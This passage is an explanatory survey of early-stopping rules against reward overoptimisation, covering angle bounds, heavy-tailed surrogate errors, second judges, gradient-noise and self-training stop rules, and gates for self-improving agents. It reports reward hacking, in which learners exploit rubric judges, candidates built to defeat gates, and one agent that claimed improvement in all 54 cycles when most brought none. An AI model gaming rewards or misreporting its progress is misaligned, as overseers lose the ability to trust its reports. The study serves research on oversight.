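The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stretches become very short. Still, it is a reason to pay for fresh judgements of the learner's current answers before deciding to end the run.

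### Stopping by the angle between two rewards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule that requires an upper limit on the angle between the surrogate reward and the true one, but no measurement of the true score during the run.

To define this angle, they describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The learner moves between a finite number of states and takes one of a finite number of actions in each. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is the list of numbers

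η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the learner is in state s and takes action a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t and the discount γ gives later times less weight. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. In this space, both the surrogate and the true objective are linear, so each has a single direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between those two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. It is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

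The possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state.

A small example shows why the faces matter. Suppose that on each job the repair assistant checks its patch with frequency x and adds a long explanation with frequency y. The surrogate is 2x + y, but the true objective is 2x − y because customers dislike the explanations. Each policy is a point (x, y) in a square, and the angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees. The assistant starts at x = y = 1/2, and training moves it in the direction that raises the surrogate fastest.

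| Stage | x | y | Surrogate | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Path reaches the side of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

On the first stretch, x rises twice as fast as y, and the true objective rises too. At the side of the square, the assistant already checks every patch, so x can't increase any more. After that, the surrogate can rise only if the assistant writes more long explanations, which lowers the true objective.

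In general, if training starts in the interior and follows the steepest path, and the angle is below 90 degrees, the true objective rises until the path first reaches a boundary. The path bends at each boundary, and the true objective may start to fall after any bend. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the surrogate's gain per unit of movement never increases along such a path. In the example, this gain drops from 2.24 to 1 when the path reaches the side of the square.

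Their main theorem uses this gain to determine whether a step is safe. Let A be the policy before the step and B the policy after it, let J₁ be the surrogate score, and let ‖R₁‖ be the length of the surrogate's reward vector after projection onto the space that contains the polytope. For an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, some true reward within θ of the surrogate is lower at B than at A if and only if

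( J₁(B) − J₁(A) ) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ × ‖R₁‖.

The proof is mostly geometric. Let φ be the angle between the step and the surrogate's direction. The left side equals cos φ × ‖R₁‖. The worst-case true reward is at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step lowers that reward if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ.

The stopping rule follows directly. Before each step, compare the surrogate's gain per unit of movement with sin θ × ‖R₁‖, and stop at the current policy if the gain is smaller. In the example, ‖R₁‖ is √5, or 2.24, with movement measured in the square. (Measuring in the full list of occupancies would divide both sides by the same factor.) The gain along the side is 1. The result depends on the limit the team assumes for θ:

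- With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.866 × 2.24 = 1.94. The gain is below it, so training stops at the side of the square with a true score of 1.25, its highest on the path.
- With θ = 20°, the threshold is 0.342 × 2.24 = 0.76. The gain is above it, so training continues and the true score falls to 1.00.

The real angle is 53 degrees, so the limit of 20 degrees was wrong and the guarantee did not apply. The surrogate's readings would not have revealed the mistake.

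A correct limit can be costly too. Suppose customers mildly liked the explanations and the true objective were 2x + y/2, which is only 13 degrees from the surrogate. With θ = 60°, the rule would still stop at the side, with a true score of 2.375 instead of the 2.5 available at the end. The rule protects against every true reward within the limit, including ones that are much less favourable than the actual one. If the gain per unit of movement declines throughout the run, a corollary states that the rule picks the checkpoint with the best worst case. (An implementer should follow the corollary. The pseudocode in the preprint appears to have the inequality reversed, so that training would continue exactly when it ought to stop.)

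Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, random state machines and a path beside a cliff. They drew pairs of rewards at random and mixed them to get surrogates at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points without the rule, and in none with it.

Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, but losses varied widely. The median loss was about 0.1 percent in the random state machines and over 40 percent in the cliff environment. Some runs ended with much more true reward than they would have had without the rule. The 19.3 percent figure also depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems overoptimise.

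Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the angle between the two rewards because they had created both. A team with a real system has to estimate it, perhaps from the kind of true measurements it would use to correct its surrogate. The estimate has to be an upper limit, because one that is too low can lead to a result as bad as training with no stopping rule. A cautiously high limit ends training early. With a limit of 10 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit of movement falls below 17 percent of its greatest possible value, and with a limit of 60 degrees it stops below 87 percent.

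The change in behaviour is also hard to measure in a large system. A language model's states include every partial answer it could write, so a team would have to estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. For now, the theorem is more useful as a warning about slow progress late in training. When the surrogate rises less for each unit of change in behaviour, a smaller disagreement between it and the true objective is enough to make the true objective fall.

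### How heavy the tail of the error is

The angle between two rewards summarises their whole disagreement in one number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead study how the surrogate's errors are distributed. They find that rare large errors determine whether strong optimisation is harmless, useless or harmful.

In their model, the surrogate score M is the true score G plus an error independent of G. If both G and the error are normally distributed, the average true score keeps rising as selection for high M gets stricter. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of surrogate score then raises the true score by an average of Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) points, which is half a point if the two variances are equal. The true score would never fall under these assumptions, so the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments must come from errors of another kind.

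The shape of the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer, makes the difference. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Take all the options with a particular surrogate score, and ask how much more common the best ones (G = 1) are than the worst ones (G = 0). The answer is the probability of an error of M − 1 divided by the probability of an error of M. The figures below are for errors with a standard deviation of 1:

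| Distribution of the error | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 | 90 | about 300 million |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, exponent 3.5 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, a high surrogate score is overwhelming evidence of a good option. With exponential errors, raising the surrogate from 2 to 20 makes no difference to the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a *weak* Goodhart effect. With power-law errors, the surrogate is most informative at moderate scores, because an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extremely large error, which is about as likely for a bad option as for a good one. As the surrogate increases, the average goal therefore rises and then falls back towards what a random choice would give, a *strong* Goodhart effect.

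A high correlation offers little protection if the tail is heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. At a correlation of 0.99, that share is the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their rough criterion would allow keeping only the best of nearly 50 billion options at a correlation of 0.99.

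The independence assumption cannot hold in every application, and without it the outcome can be worse. If the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the average value of the goal can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero at every goal value. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the surrogate stays excellent however strict the selection is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 settings, the surrogate and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest surrogate score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. The simulation is too simple to represent any real platform, but it shows that a surrogate can correlate well with the true goal overall and still give its highest score to a poor setting.

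The repair team can't easily learn which case it is in. A few hundred follow-ups would mostly reveal ordinary errors, but training may push the assistant towards errors that occur once in a million patches. The model also describes a choice from a fixed pool, as in best-of-n sampling. Training creates new options, so the tail in a sample taken from the assistant before training may be lighter than the one the learner eventually finds.

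### A stronger judge during training

More recent experiments track a second score that training does not use. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from *rubrics*, lists of criteria such as "well-organized" or a particular medical fact. A cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the share met. Every 20 steps, the researchers gave the learner questions from a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger model from another company that cost 20 times as much per word and played no part in training.

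In the main medical run, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between the judges widened from 29 points to 44. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46 percent at step 600.

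The questions were new to the learner in both runs, but the training judge's scores on them still did not reveal the decline. A patience rule based on those scores would have let training continue well past the peak. In the medical run, the learner was scoring about 98 percent on the reward, which looks like success.

Yang and colleagues don't assume the stronger judge is correct. They argue that a constant bias in the judge would shift its whole curve but could not bend it downwards, though errors that change as the learner changes could. The learner's answers support their interpretation. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

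As a remedy, they leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that the learner can't rely on any single criterion being rewarded. The table compares ordinary training with 50 percent dropout for the largest model (8 billion parameters). All scores come from the stronger judge.

| Run | Best score in 600 steps | Average score, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, ordinary | 31.2% | 28.2% |
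| Medical, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, ordinary | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout helped most after the peak. A team that kept the best checkpoint of an ordinary run would have scored higher than one that used dropout and kept training, by about 1 point in medicine and 10 in science. On these figures, stopping at the right time improved the score more than dropout did. Part of that advantage is luck, since the best score is the highest of about 30 readings, and each figure comes from a single run. Dropout is still useful to a team that can't afford the stronger judge, because it reduces how much the score falls when training stops late.

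### Stopping on two declines in a row

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such a second score to stop training automatically. It is designed for companies that train many customers' models on shared processors. The rule tracks each job's score on an evaluation that training does not optimise. If the score falls at two successive checks, the rule ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

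Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in a simulator of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They programmed 60 percent of the runs to peak between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then decline. The other 40 percent kept improving to the end. The rules took each run's readings as input, but not which kind of run it was.

| Rule | Declining runs it stopped | Improving runs it stopped | Share of its stops that were right |
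|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Halfway through every such run | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |

The comparison is a sound reason not to stop on the training loss, which levelled off at about the same stage in both kinds of run. The 98 percent precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common declining runs are. If only one run in 20 declined, the same detection rates would give a precision of about 78 percent.

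The simulator also had no runs of this type that levelled off. When a score is flat, any two successive declines are due to noise, and six independent readings include two declines in a row in 52 percent of runs. Stopping such a run does no harm if the score would have stayed flat, but it gives up any late improvement.

The checks came every 15 percent of a run's planned length, so the rule acted late. If the best reading comes 60 percent of the way through, the declines come at 75 and 90 percent, leaving only a tenth of the run to save. In the simulation, the rule saved 9.9 percent of the planned computing. Checking every 5 percent raised this to 24 percent, not counting the computing used by the extra checks.

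Zhang and colleagues assumed that the evaluation score is the quality the customer wants. Their experiment tests how well a rule detects a decline in that score, but not whether the score declines when the true objective does.

### Whether a second score solves the problem or moves it

A second score helps because training does not directly optimize it. Training adjusts the learner thousands of times to improve the first score, while the team uses the second only to choose among perhaps 30 checkpoints. This selection is mild, and the margin for many checks can account for it.

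But the second score is also a surrogate, and it misses whatever its judge fails to notice. Return to the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, where the true score peaks at d = 2. Suppose the second judge sees all of the benefit but only a share w of the harm, so that its score is d(α − wβd). That score peaks at d = α/(2wβ), which is further out than the true peak:

| Share of the harm the judge sees | Where its score peaks | True score there |
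|---|---|---|
| 100% | d = 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | d = 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 60% | d = 3.3 | 0.56 |
| 50% | d = 4.0 | 0.00 |

In this model, a second judge that misses a fifth of the harm is nearly as good as a perfect one. If it misses half, a team that stops at the peak of its score has already lost everything it gained. Using the second score changes the stopping point, but whether that point is close enough to the true peak depends on how much of the same harm the judges miss.

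Two judges of the same kind probably overlook much of the same harm. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that replacing human raters with a language model shifts the gap between reward and intent instead of closing it, because the reward inherits the judging model's blind spots. They add that judges and learners that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots. Gao and colleagues caution that the gold and surrogate reward models in their own experiment may have had correlated errors. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using judges from different companies, but both judges were language models using the same rubrics.

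The team also has to keep the second score out of training. If they add it to the reward, the learner starts to exploit it as well, and the team needs a third score. The same thing happens more slowly if the team keeps changing the reward or the data until the second score improves.

A few true judgements are therefore most informative when used to compare the checkpoint where the second score peaks with an earlier one. If the earlier checkpoint does better on the true objective, the second judge is missing too much of the harm. For the repair team, a language model that reads patches would be a cheap second judge and might detect code written only to satisfy the tests. Like the tests, it would probably miss faults that appear after weeks of use, which the team can find only by following up repairs.

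## Stopping without a held-out score

A second score, like the first, requires held-out tasks and a way to mark the learner's work on them, and some teams can't provide either. A team with few examples can't spare many for testing. In *active learning*, the learner picks the examples that people label, so that they can label fewer. *Stopping Active Learning based on Predicted Change of F Measure* (2019) points out that labelling a large held-out set defeats this purpose.

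Testing an agent during training can also take more attempts than the training itself. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) improves an agent's written instructions in 14 steps of 16 tasks each, which takes 224 attempts. Checking the agent on 40 validation tasks after every step takes another 560, and a single attempt can last half an hour.

Stopping rules for these cases use what training already produces, such as predictions, gradients or feedback, and each relies on an assumption in place of a held-out set.

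### Predictions that stop changing

People who label examples for a learner want to stop when more labels no longer improve it. In *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2009) judge this by whether the learner's predictions still change. After each batch of labels, they train a new model, run it on a "stop set" of 2,000 examples that need no labels, and compare its predictions with the previous model's.

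The percentage of matching predictions would be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. They therefore use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e).

A_o is the share of examples on which the two models agree, and A_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model gives each answer. Labelling stops when the average κ of the last three pairs of models exceeds 0.99.

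Requiring κ to exceed 0.99 is strict. If two spam filters each mark 10 percent of messages as spam, they would agree by chance on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 percent of them, so they can disagree on at most three of the 2,000 messages. If each marks half the messages as spam, they can disagree on at most nine.

Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker tested the rule on 11 datasets for classifying text and recognising names. It used 2,152 labels on average, compared with 28,509 for labelling everything. The average F-measure, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was 81.7 with the rule and 81.3 with all the labels. An older rule, which stops when the learner's confidence keeps falling, was far less reliable. It used all 56,000 labels on one dataset, and on another it stopped after 181 labels with an F-measure of 18.

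Stopping early lowered performance on some datasets. On a task of recognising mentions of DNA, the stability rule stopped at 4,020 labels with an F-measure of 82.4, while a more cautious rule reached 84.5 with 7,200 labels. Users can decide whether a gain of about two points justifies 3,180 more labels, and can make the rule more or less cautious by changing the threshold or the number of pairs it averages.

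Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, prove that the rule limits how much the score can have changed. If κ between two successive models exceeds T, their F-measures on the stop set differ by at most

4(1 − T) / T,

on a scale from 0 to 1. For T = 0.99 that is 0.04, or four points. The limit applies to one step, so a learner that improves slowly could pass the test at every step and still gain a lot over ten of them. Smaller batches of labels make this more likely, because successive models then differ less whether or not the learner has finished.

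The stop set must also be large enough and resemble the examples the learner will be used on. In the original experiments, the estimate of κ had a standard error of about 0.005, which is half the distance between the threshold and perfect agreement. A team can reduce this error with little effort by adding more unlabelled examples.

The rule's main assumption is that a learner has finished improving once its predictions settle, and using more unlabelled examples does not make this more likely to be true. Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledge that the rule does not measure whether the settled predictions are correct. In Lu's experiment, when rare inputs made up a tenth of the data, a similar rule stopped the learner while its error was too high in nearly a third of trials.

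### Gradients that look like sampling noise

A network's gradients give more direct evidence of whether it can still learn from its training data. For each weight, an example's gradient measures how the error on that example would change if the weight changed slightly. Training adjusts the weights using the average gradient over the examples. Because the examples are a sample, this average has a standard error, and late in training the average may be no larger than chance would produce.

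Maren Mahsereci and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule in 2017, in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*. Let M be the number of training examples and D the number of weights. For weight k, let g_k be the average gradient and s_k² the variance of the gradient across examples. Training stops when

(1/D) × Σ M g_k² / s_k² < 1,

where the sum runs over all the weights. A weight contributes exactly 1 if its average gradient is one standard error away from zero.

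For a single weight with s = 2 and 100 training examples, the standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2. If the average gradient is 0.5, the left side is 6.25 and training continues. If the gradient falls to 0.15, the left side is 0.56 and training stops. With 10,000 examples, the standard error would be 0.02, so a gradient of 0.15 would be clear evidence of something left to learn, and training would continue.

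Most networks train on small random batches, and the same formula applies with the batch size in place of M. A batch of 100 from a set of 10,000 has ten times the standard error of the full set, so the rule may stop training while the full set could still improve the network. Computing the variances adds about 25 percent to the computation in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

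Mahsereci and colleagues tested the gradient rule on small problems, including breast cancer data and handwritten digits. On the breast cancer data, the rule stopped even though the held-out loss fell throughout the run. The two criteria can therefore disagree, but a falling held-out loss is hardly evidence that stopping was right.

The rule assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the learner will face. It also treats the weights as unrelated and assumes they all settle at about the same speed. When layers learn at different speeds, Mahsereci and colleagues suggest a separate test for each group of weights. Strictly, the rule should use the variance at the best possible weights, but nobody knows those weights, so the researchers use the variance at the current ones. This substitution is reasonable only near the end of training. On a plateau in the middle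 of a run, the gradients can also be small compared with the noise, and the rule would then stop too early.

### A bound computed from the training data

If theory could predict the error on new examples from the training data alone, a team could stop training when the predicted error is lowest. Vilares Ferro, Doval Mosquera and colleagues (2024) review older attempts at this in *Early Stopping by Correlating Online Indicators in Neural Networks*. They find that one rule can stop training immediately because its measure turns negative, and that others require enormous samples or quantities that nobody can compute from the data.

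Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, propose a rule for linear models that a team can compute. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a linear model with a list of weights a, it leads to this bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new examples ≤ training error + 2C‖a‖/√n + ε.

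Both errors are average absolute errors, n is the number of training examples, C is a limit on the size of the inputs, and ‖a‖ is the norm of the weight vector. Training starts with all weights at zero. As it proceeds, the training error falls and ‖a‖ grows, so their sum usually falls and then rises. The rule stops training where the sum is lowest. The last term, ε, doesn't change during training, so it doesn't affect the stopping time.

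The figures below are invented, with C = 1 and labels of −1 or 1. The last two columns leave out ε.

| Length of the weight list | Training error | Bound, 400 examples | Bound, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

With 400 examples, training should stop when the length reaches about 2. With 10,000, it should continue to at least 3.

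A team can find this point without training anything. In a linear model trained on squared error, the training errors at any time t are a sum of parts that each shrink as exp(−λt), and the data determine every rate λ. Hoang and colleagues solve for the time at which the bound stops falling, and also give an approximation:

t ≈ (1/λ₁) × ln(Γ/Ω).

Here λ₁ is the fastest rate, Γ measures how strongly the main patterns in the data push the bound down at the start, and Ω measures the net effect of everything that works against them. The stopping time therefore grows with the ratio of Γ to Ω. Hoang and colleagues report that, in their examples, this bound on absolute errors gives a stopping time much closer to the best one on test data than a similar bound on squared errors does.

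The bound is much less useful as a guarantee of performance. Hoang and colleagues define ε as 3M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where M limits the size of any single error and equals 2 for two-class problems. With 400 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.41. Adding it to the lowest value in the table gives 1.06, which is higher than the error of 1 from a model that always predicts zero. The rule relies on the lowest point of this loose bound being close to the lowest point of the true error, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

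It also requires independent examples and is designed for models with no more parameters than examples, which excludes most modern networks. Hoang and colleagues work within the parameter limit by using *linear probing*, which freezes a network and trains only a linear model on the features it computes. Since the bound can fall again later, as in a second descent, they also calculate its value after unlimited training. If that value is lower than at the proposed stopping time, stopping early may not be worthwhile.

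### Self-generated data with nothing new

Some language models train on problems they write themselves. In each round, a Questioner model writes questions, and a Solver model answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and both models train on the results. In many such systems, performance rises for several rounds and then declines.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure how much new material each round contains. They fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to the questions and answers of round t − 1, then use it to score that round and the next. The score ℓ(x) of a text x is the average of −ln(probability) over its tokens, so it is high for text that the small model predicts badly. The *learnable information gain* of round t is

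C_t = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1.

Training stops when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value, C₁, for two rounds in a row.

If the small model fitted the previous round exactly, the gain would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in *entropy*, a measure of how varied the data are. These two parts can cancel. Suppose the Questioner wrote four kinds of question equally often in one round and only one of those kinds in the next. The KL divergence is ln 4 and the entropy falls by ln 4, so the gain is zero, as if nothing had changed. This is acceptable for a stopping rule, because the learner gets nothing new in either case. However, a round of random text would have a large gain even though its novelty is worthless.

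In Wang and colleagues' main example, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on mathematics for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0 percent at round 4. They date the decline from round 9, although their measurements show accuracy had already fallen to 38.3 percent by round 8. By round 15 it was 28.9 percent, and the model was finding about half as many different correct solutions per problem as at its peak. Other signals, such as the variety of the model's wording, gave no clear warning. But Wang and colleagues checked the Solver's answers against known correct ones in this run, so it didn't test a loop without labels.

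They also compared four stopping rules on this run and on runs of five published self-training methods. The first rule keeps the model from round 15. The second stops when held-out accuracy has not improved for two rounds and keeps the best checkpoint. The third picks the checkpoint with the best test score, which a real team couldn't do. The fourth uses only the information gain. Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent, with the selected round in brackets for the last three rules.

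| Training method | Last round | Held-out accuracy | Best on the test | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 28.9 | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) |
| STaR | 36.4 | 45.2 (8) | 45.4 (9) | 44.9 (6) |
| SPIN | 37.4 | 47.6 (7) | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) |
| AZR | 41.6 | 48.1 (8) | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) |
| R-Zero | 44.3 | 48.6 (10) | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5 | 49.6 (9) | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) |
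| Average | 39.0 | 47.0 | 47.1 | 46.3 |

The gain rule avoided about 90 percent of the loss caused by training to round 15. Stopping on held-out accuracy did slightly better in five of the six runs and equally well in the other, so a team that has a held-out set should probably use it. Round 15 is a weak comparison, because the gain rule always selected a round between 4 and 8, and Wang and colleagues don't report how a fixed stop at, say, round 7 would have done.

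The rule adds about 2 percent to the computation in each round for a model with 8 billion parameters. It is also fairly insensitive to the threshold. Halving or doubling the threshold changed average accuracy in mathematics by less than half a point, and tripling it lowered accuracy by about one point.

A change of subject can make the warning come too late. When one run switched from mathematics to programming, a small model fitted to the last mathematics round produced a warning two rounds after accuracy peaked. Refitting it on the first programming round moved the warning to one round before the peak. The method assumes that learning ends when successive rounds look alike, and measuring that similarity requires a reference model that matches the current task.

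### Feedback that repeats itself

*SELFOP* applies a similar idea to an agent whose model stays fixed while its written instructions change. After each batch of 16 tasks, a language model reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes changes to the instructions. It groups similar proposals and drops those that too few tasks support. It then labels each remaining proposal as new if the instructions don't yet cover the problem, or as covered if they do but the agent isn't following them well.

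Early on, most proposals are new. As the instructions improve, more of the proposals repeat what is already there. Let p be the share of new proposals among the K that remain. Ullah and colleagues compare p with a noise floor p₀ of 0.073, the share that still looked new after earlier runs had stopped improving:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / K ).

They calculate z over a moving window of three steps and stop when it is below 1 three times in a row. This adapts Mahsereci and colleagues' gradient rule to written feedback. With ten proposals, for example, one new proposal gives z = 0.3, which counts as noise, while two give z = 1.5, which counts as a reason to continue.

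In the experiment, the rule chose the instructions from step 8, which solved 55 percent of 80 test tasks. The instructions with the best score on 40 validation tasks came from step 11 and solved 51 percent of the test tasks. The instructions with the best test score came from step 12 and solved 56.2 percent.

A difference of four points on 80 tasks is about three tasks, which could easily be chance. Even if the two checkpoints differed on only those three tasks, one of two equally good checkpoints would do better on all three a quarter of the time. Ullah and colleagues argue that the gap is larger than the two to three points the score moved when they repeated one evaluation. But those repeats used the same 80 tasks, so they don't measure how much the score varies with the choice of tasks.

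The experiment's log records no committed edit to the instructions at step 12, only reinforcement of existing ones, yet the test score was about five points higher than at step 11. If the instructions were practically the same, noise alone produced a larger difference in score than the one between the two stopping rules. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the rule can find a decent checkpoint without validation runs, but not that it finds a better one than validation does.

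The rule also depends partly on held-out scores. Ullah and colleagues set the noise floor from ten earlier runs that they had scored on validation tasks, and they chose the three-step window by examining several runs. A team with a different kind of task would have to assume the same settings apply or do similar runs of its own.

### Learners that settle on a wrong answer

All these signals can show that a learner has stopped changing, or has stopped learning from its data, even when what it has learned is wrong. Suppose a Solver answers a question eight times and gives the same wrong answer in five of them. That answer wins the majority vote, so training rewards it as correct. After a few rounds all eight attempts may agree, and a loop like Wang and colleagues' then discards the question as too easy. By then the Solver's predictions on the question are stable, and the question adds nothing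 to the information gain.

More rounds can't be relied on to fix this. Wang and colleagues prove that a loop with no outside source of information can't increase the information the model's weights contain about the ability it is meant to learn. The loop can make better use of what the model already has, which is presumably why accuracy rises at first, but correcting a shared mistake requires outside information, such as checked answers.

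The gradient and Rademacher rules are more useful because they estimate whether further training would reduce the error on new examples, but they measure that error against the same kind of labels the learner trained on. If the repair team's training tests accept some faulty patches, the gradients will shrink towards noise as the assistant learns to pass those tests, and the Rademacher bound will limit only how often it fails them. Feedback on the agent's instructions has the same problem. A fault that appears a month after a repair causes no failed test during training, so it prompts no proposal, and new proposals run out whether or not the repairs last.

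## Agents that judge their own progress

Besides supplying the evidence for a stopping rule, an agent that edits its own instructions or code can propose changes to itself, judge whether they helped, and decide when it has nothing left to improve.

### Two decisions in one loop

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe the core of such a loop, to which a stopping decision has to be added:

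1. The current version of the agent proposes a changed version.
2. A *gate*, a procedure that always returns "accept" or "reject", evaluates the proposal.
3. If the gate accepts, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.
4. The loop starts again or ends.

Step 2 uses the surrogate to choose which version to keep, and step 4 uses it to determine whether the work is done. The gate can be a set of tests, a reward model or the agent's own opinion. For example, if the repair assistant rewrites its instructions for diagnosing faults, the gate might run both versions on the 200 held-out jobs and accept the one that solves more.

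A mistake at step 2 affects everything after it, because the accepted version writes the next proposal. It can also make step 4 fail. For example, if the loop ends after three rejections in a row, it will never end when the gate accepts everything, and it will end while good changes are still available when the gate is too strict.

### A rising score and a falling one

An agent can get worse with every change a gate accepts, even if the gate measures its surrogate perfectly. Moser and colleagues prove this with a timed test. In an example with ten tasks, the timed score counts correct answers that arrive within the time limit, and the true score counts all correct answers, including late ones.

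The first version of the agent gets all ten tasks right but is too slow on every one. Each change then makes one of the slow, correct answers fast and another wrong.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
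| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes, and the timed score did go up each time. This requires no deception, and no version needs to contain any information about the gate. Under the time limit, a slow correct answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so making a slow correct answer wrong doesn't lower the score, while making it fast enough adds a point. An agent that was only trying to work faster could make the same changes.

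Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed time limit for routine checks and an occasional test with a longer limit. The longer test has to include an old version. At version 5 the timed score and the true score are both 5, so testing only the latest version under both limits would show no discrepancy. The loss appears when version 0 runs under the longer limit and scores 10.

This is a constructed example, so we can't use it to estimate how often real loops drift like this. A version that answered all ten tasks quickly would beat every version in the table, and the gate would accept it if the agent proposed it. The proof shows that even if every accepted change passed a sound test, we can't conclude that the agent is better than when it started.

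A candidate can also be designed to defeat a gate. Moser and colleagues construct one that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself, and then answers wrongly if the gate accepts and correctly if it rejects. Either verdict is a mistake, so no fully automatic gate can be right about every program. A time limit blocks this construction, because a candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time. It doesn't prevent the drift in the table, which happens within the limit. The theorem also doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

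### An agent's account and a count of sign-ups

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measured how far an agent's own account can differ from results. Their agent edited a small web application to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator counted sign-ups using four of the application's features: whether it had a clear sign-up button, page size, number of steps and text length. The agent couldn't reach the simulator or change its count.

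Park and Choi compared three gates for accepting an agent's changes, with three runs for each. Each run had six cycles, and rejected changes were undone. The first gate accepted a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why. The second was a stronger language model, told to reject anything unconvincing, that read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. The application started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

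| Gate | Accepted, of changes that didn't help | Accepted, of changes that helped | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. In one run that relied on its claims, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added social proof, an email field and a customer's testimonial, all standard advice for sign-up pages, and sign-ups fell to 91.

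The stronger model accepted some bad changes and rejected some good ones. For example, it accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which made the page larger and reduced sign-ups by 23. It could work out the page's size from the files, but not how much size mattered to the simulated visitors. On a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements, such as having exactly three steps, it made no errors. Half of the changes accepted on the agent's own claims still achieved nothing.

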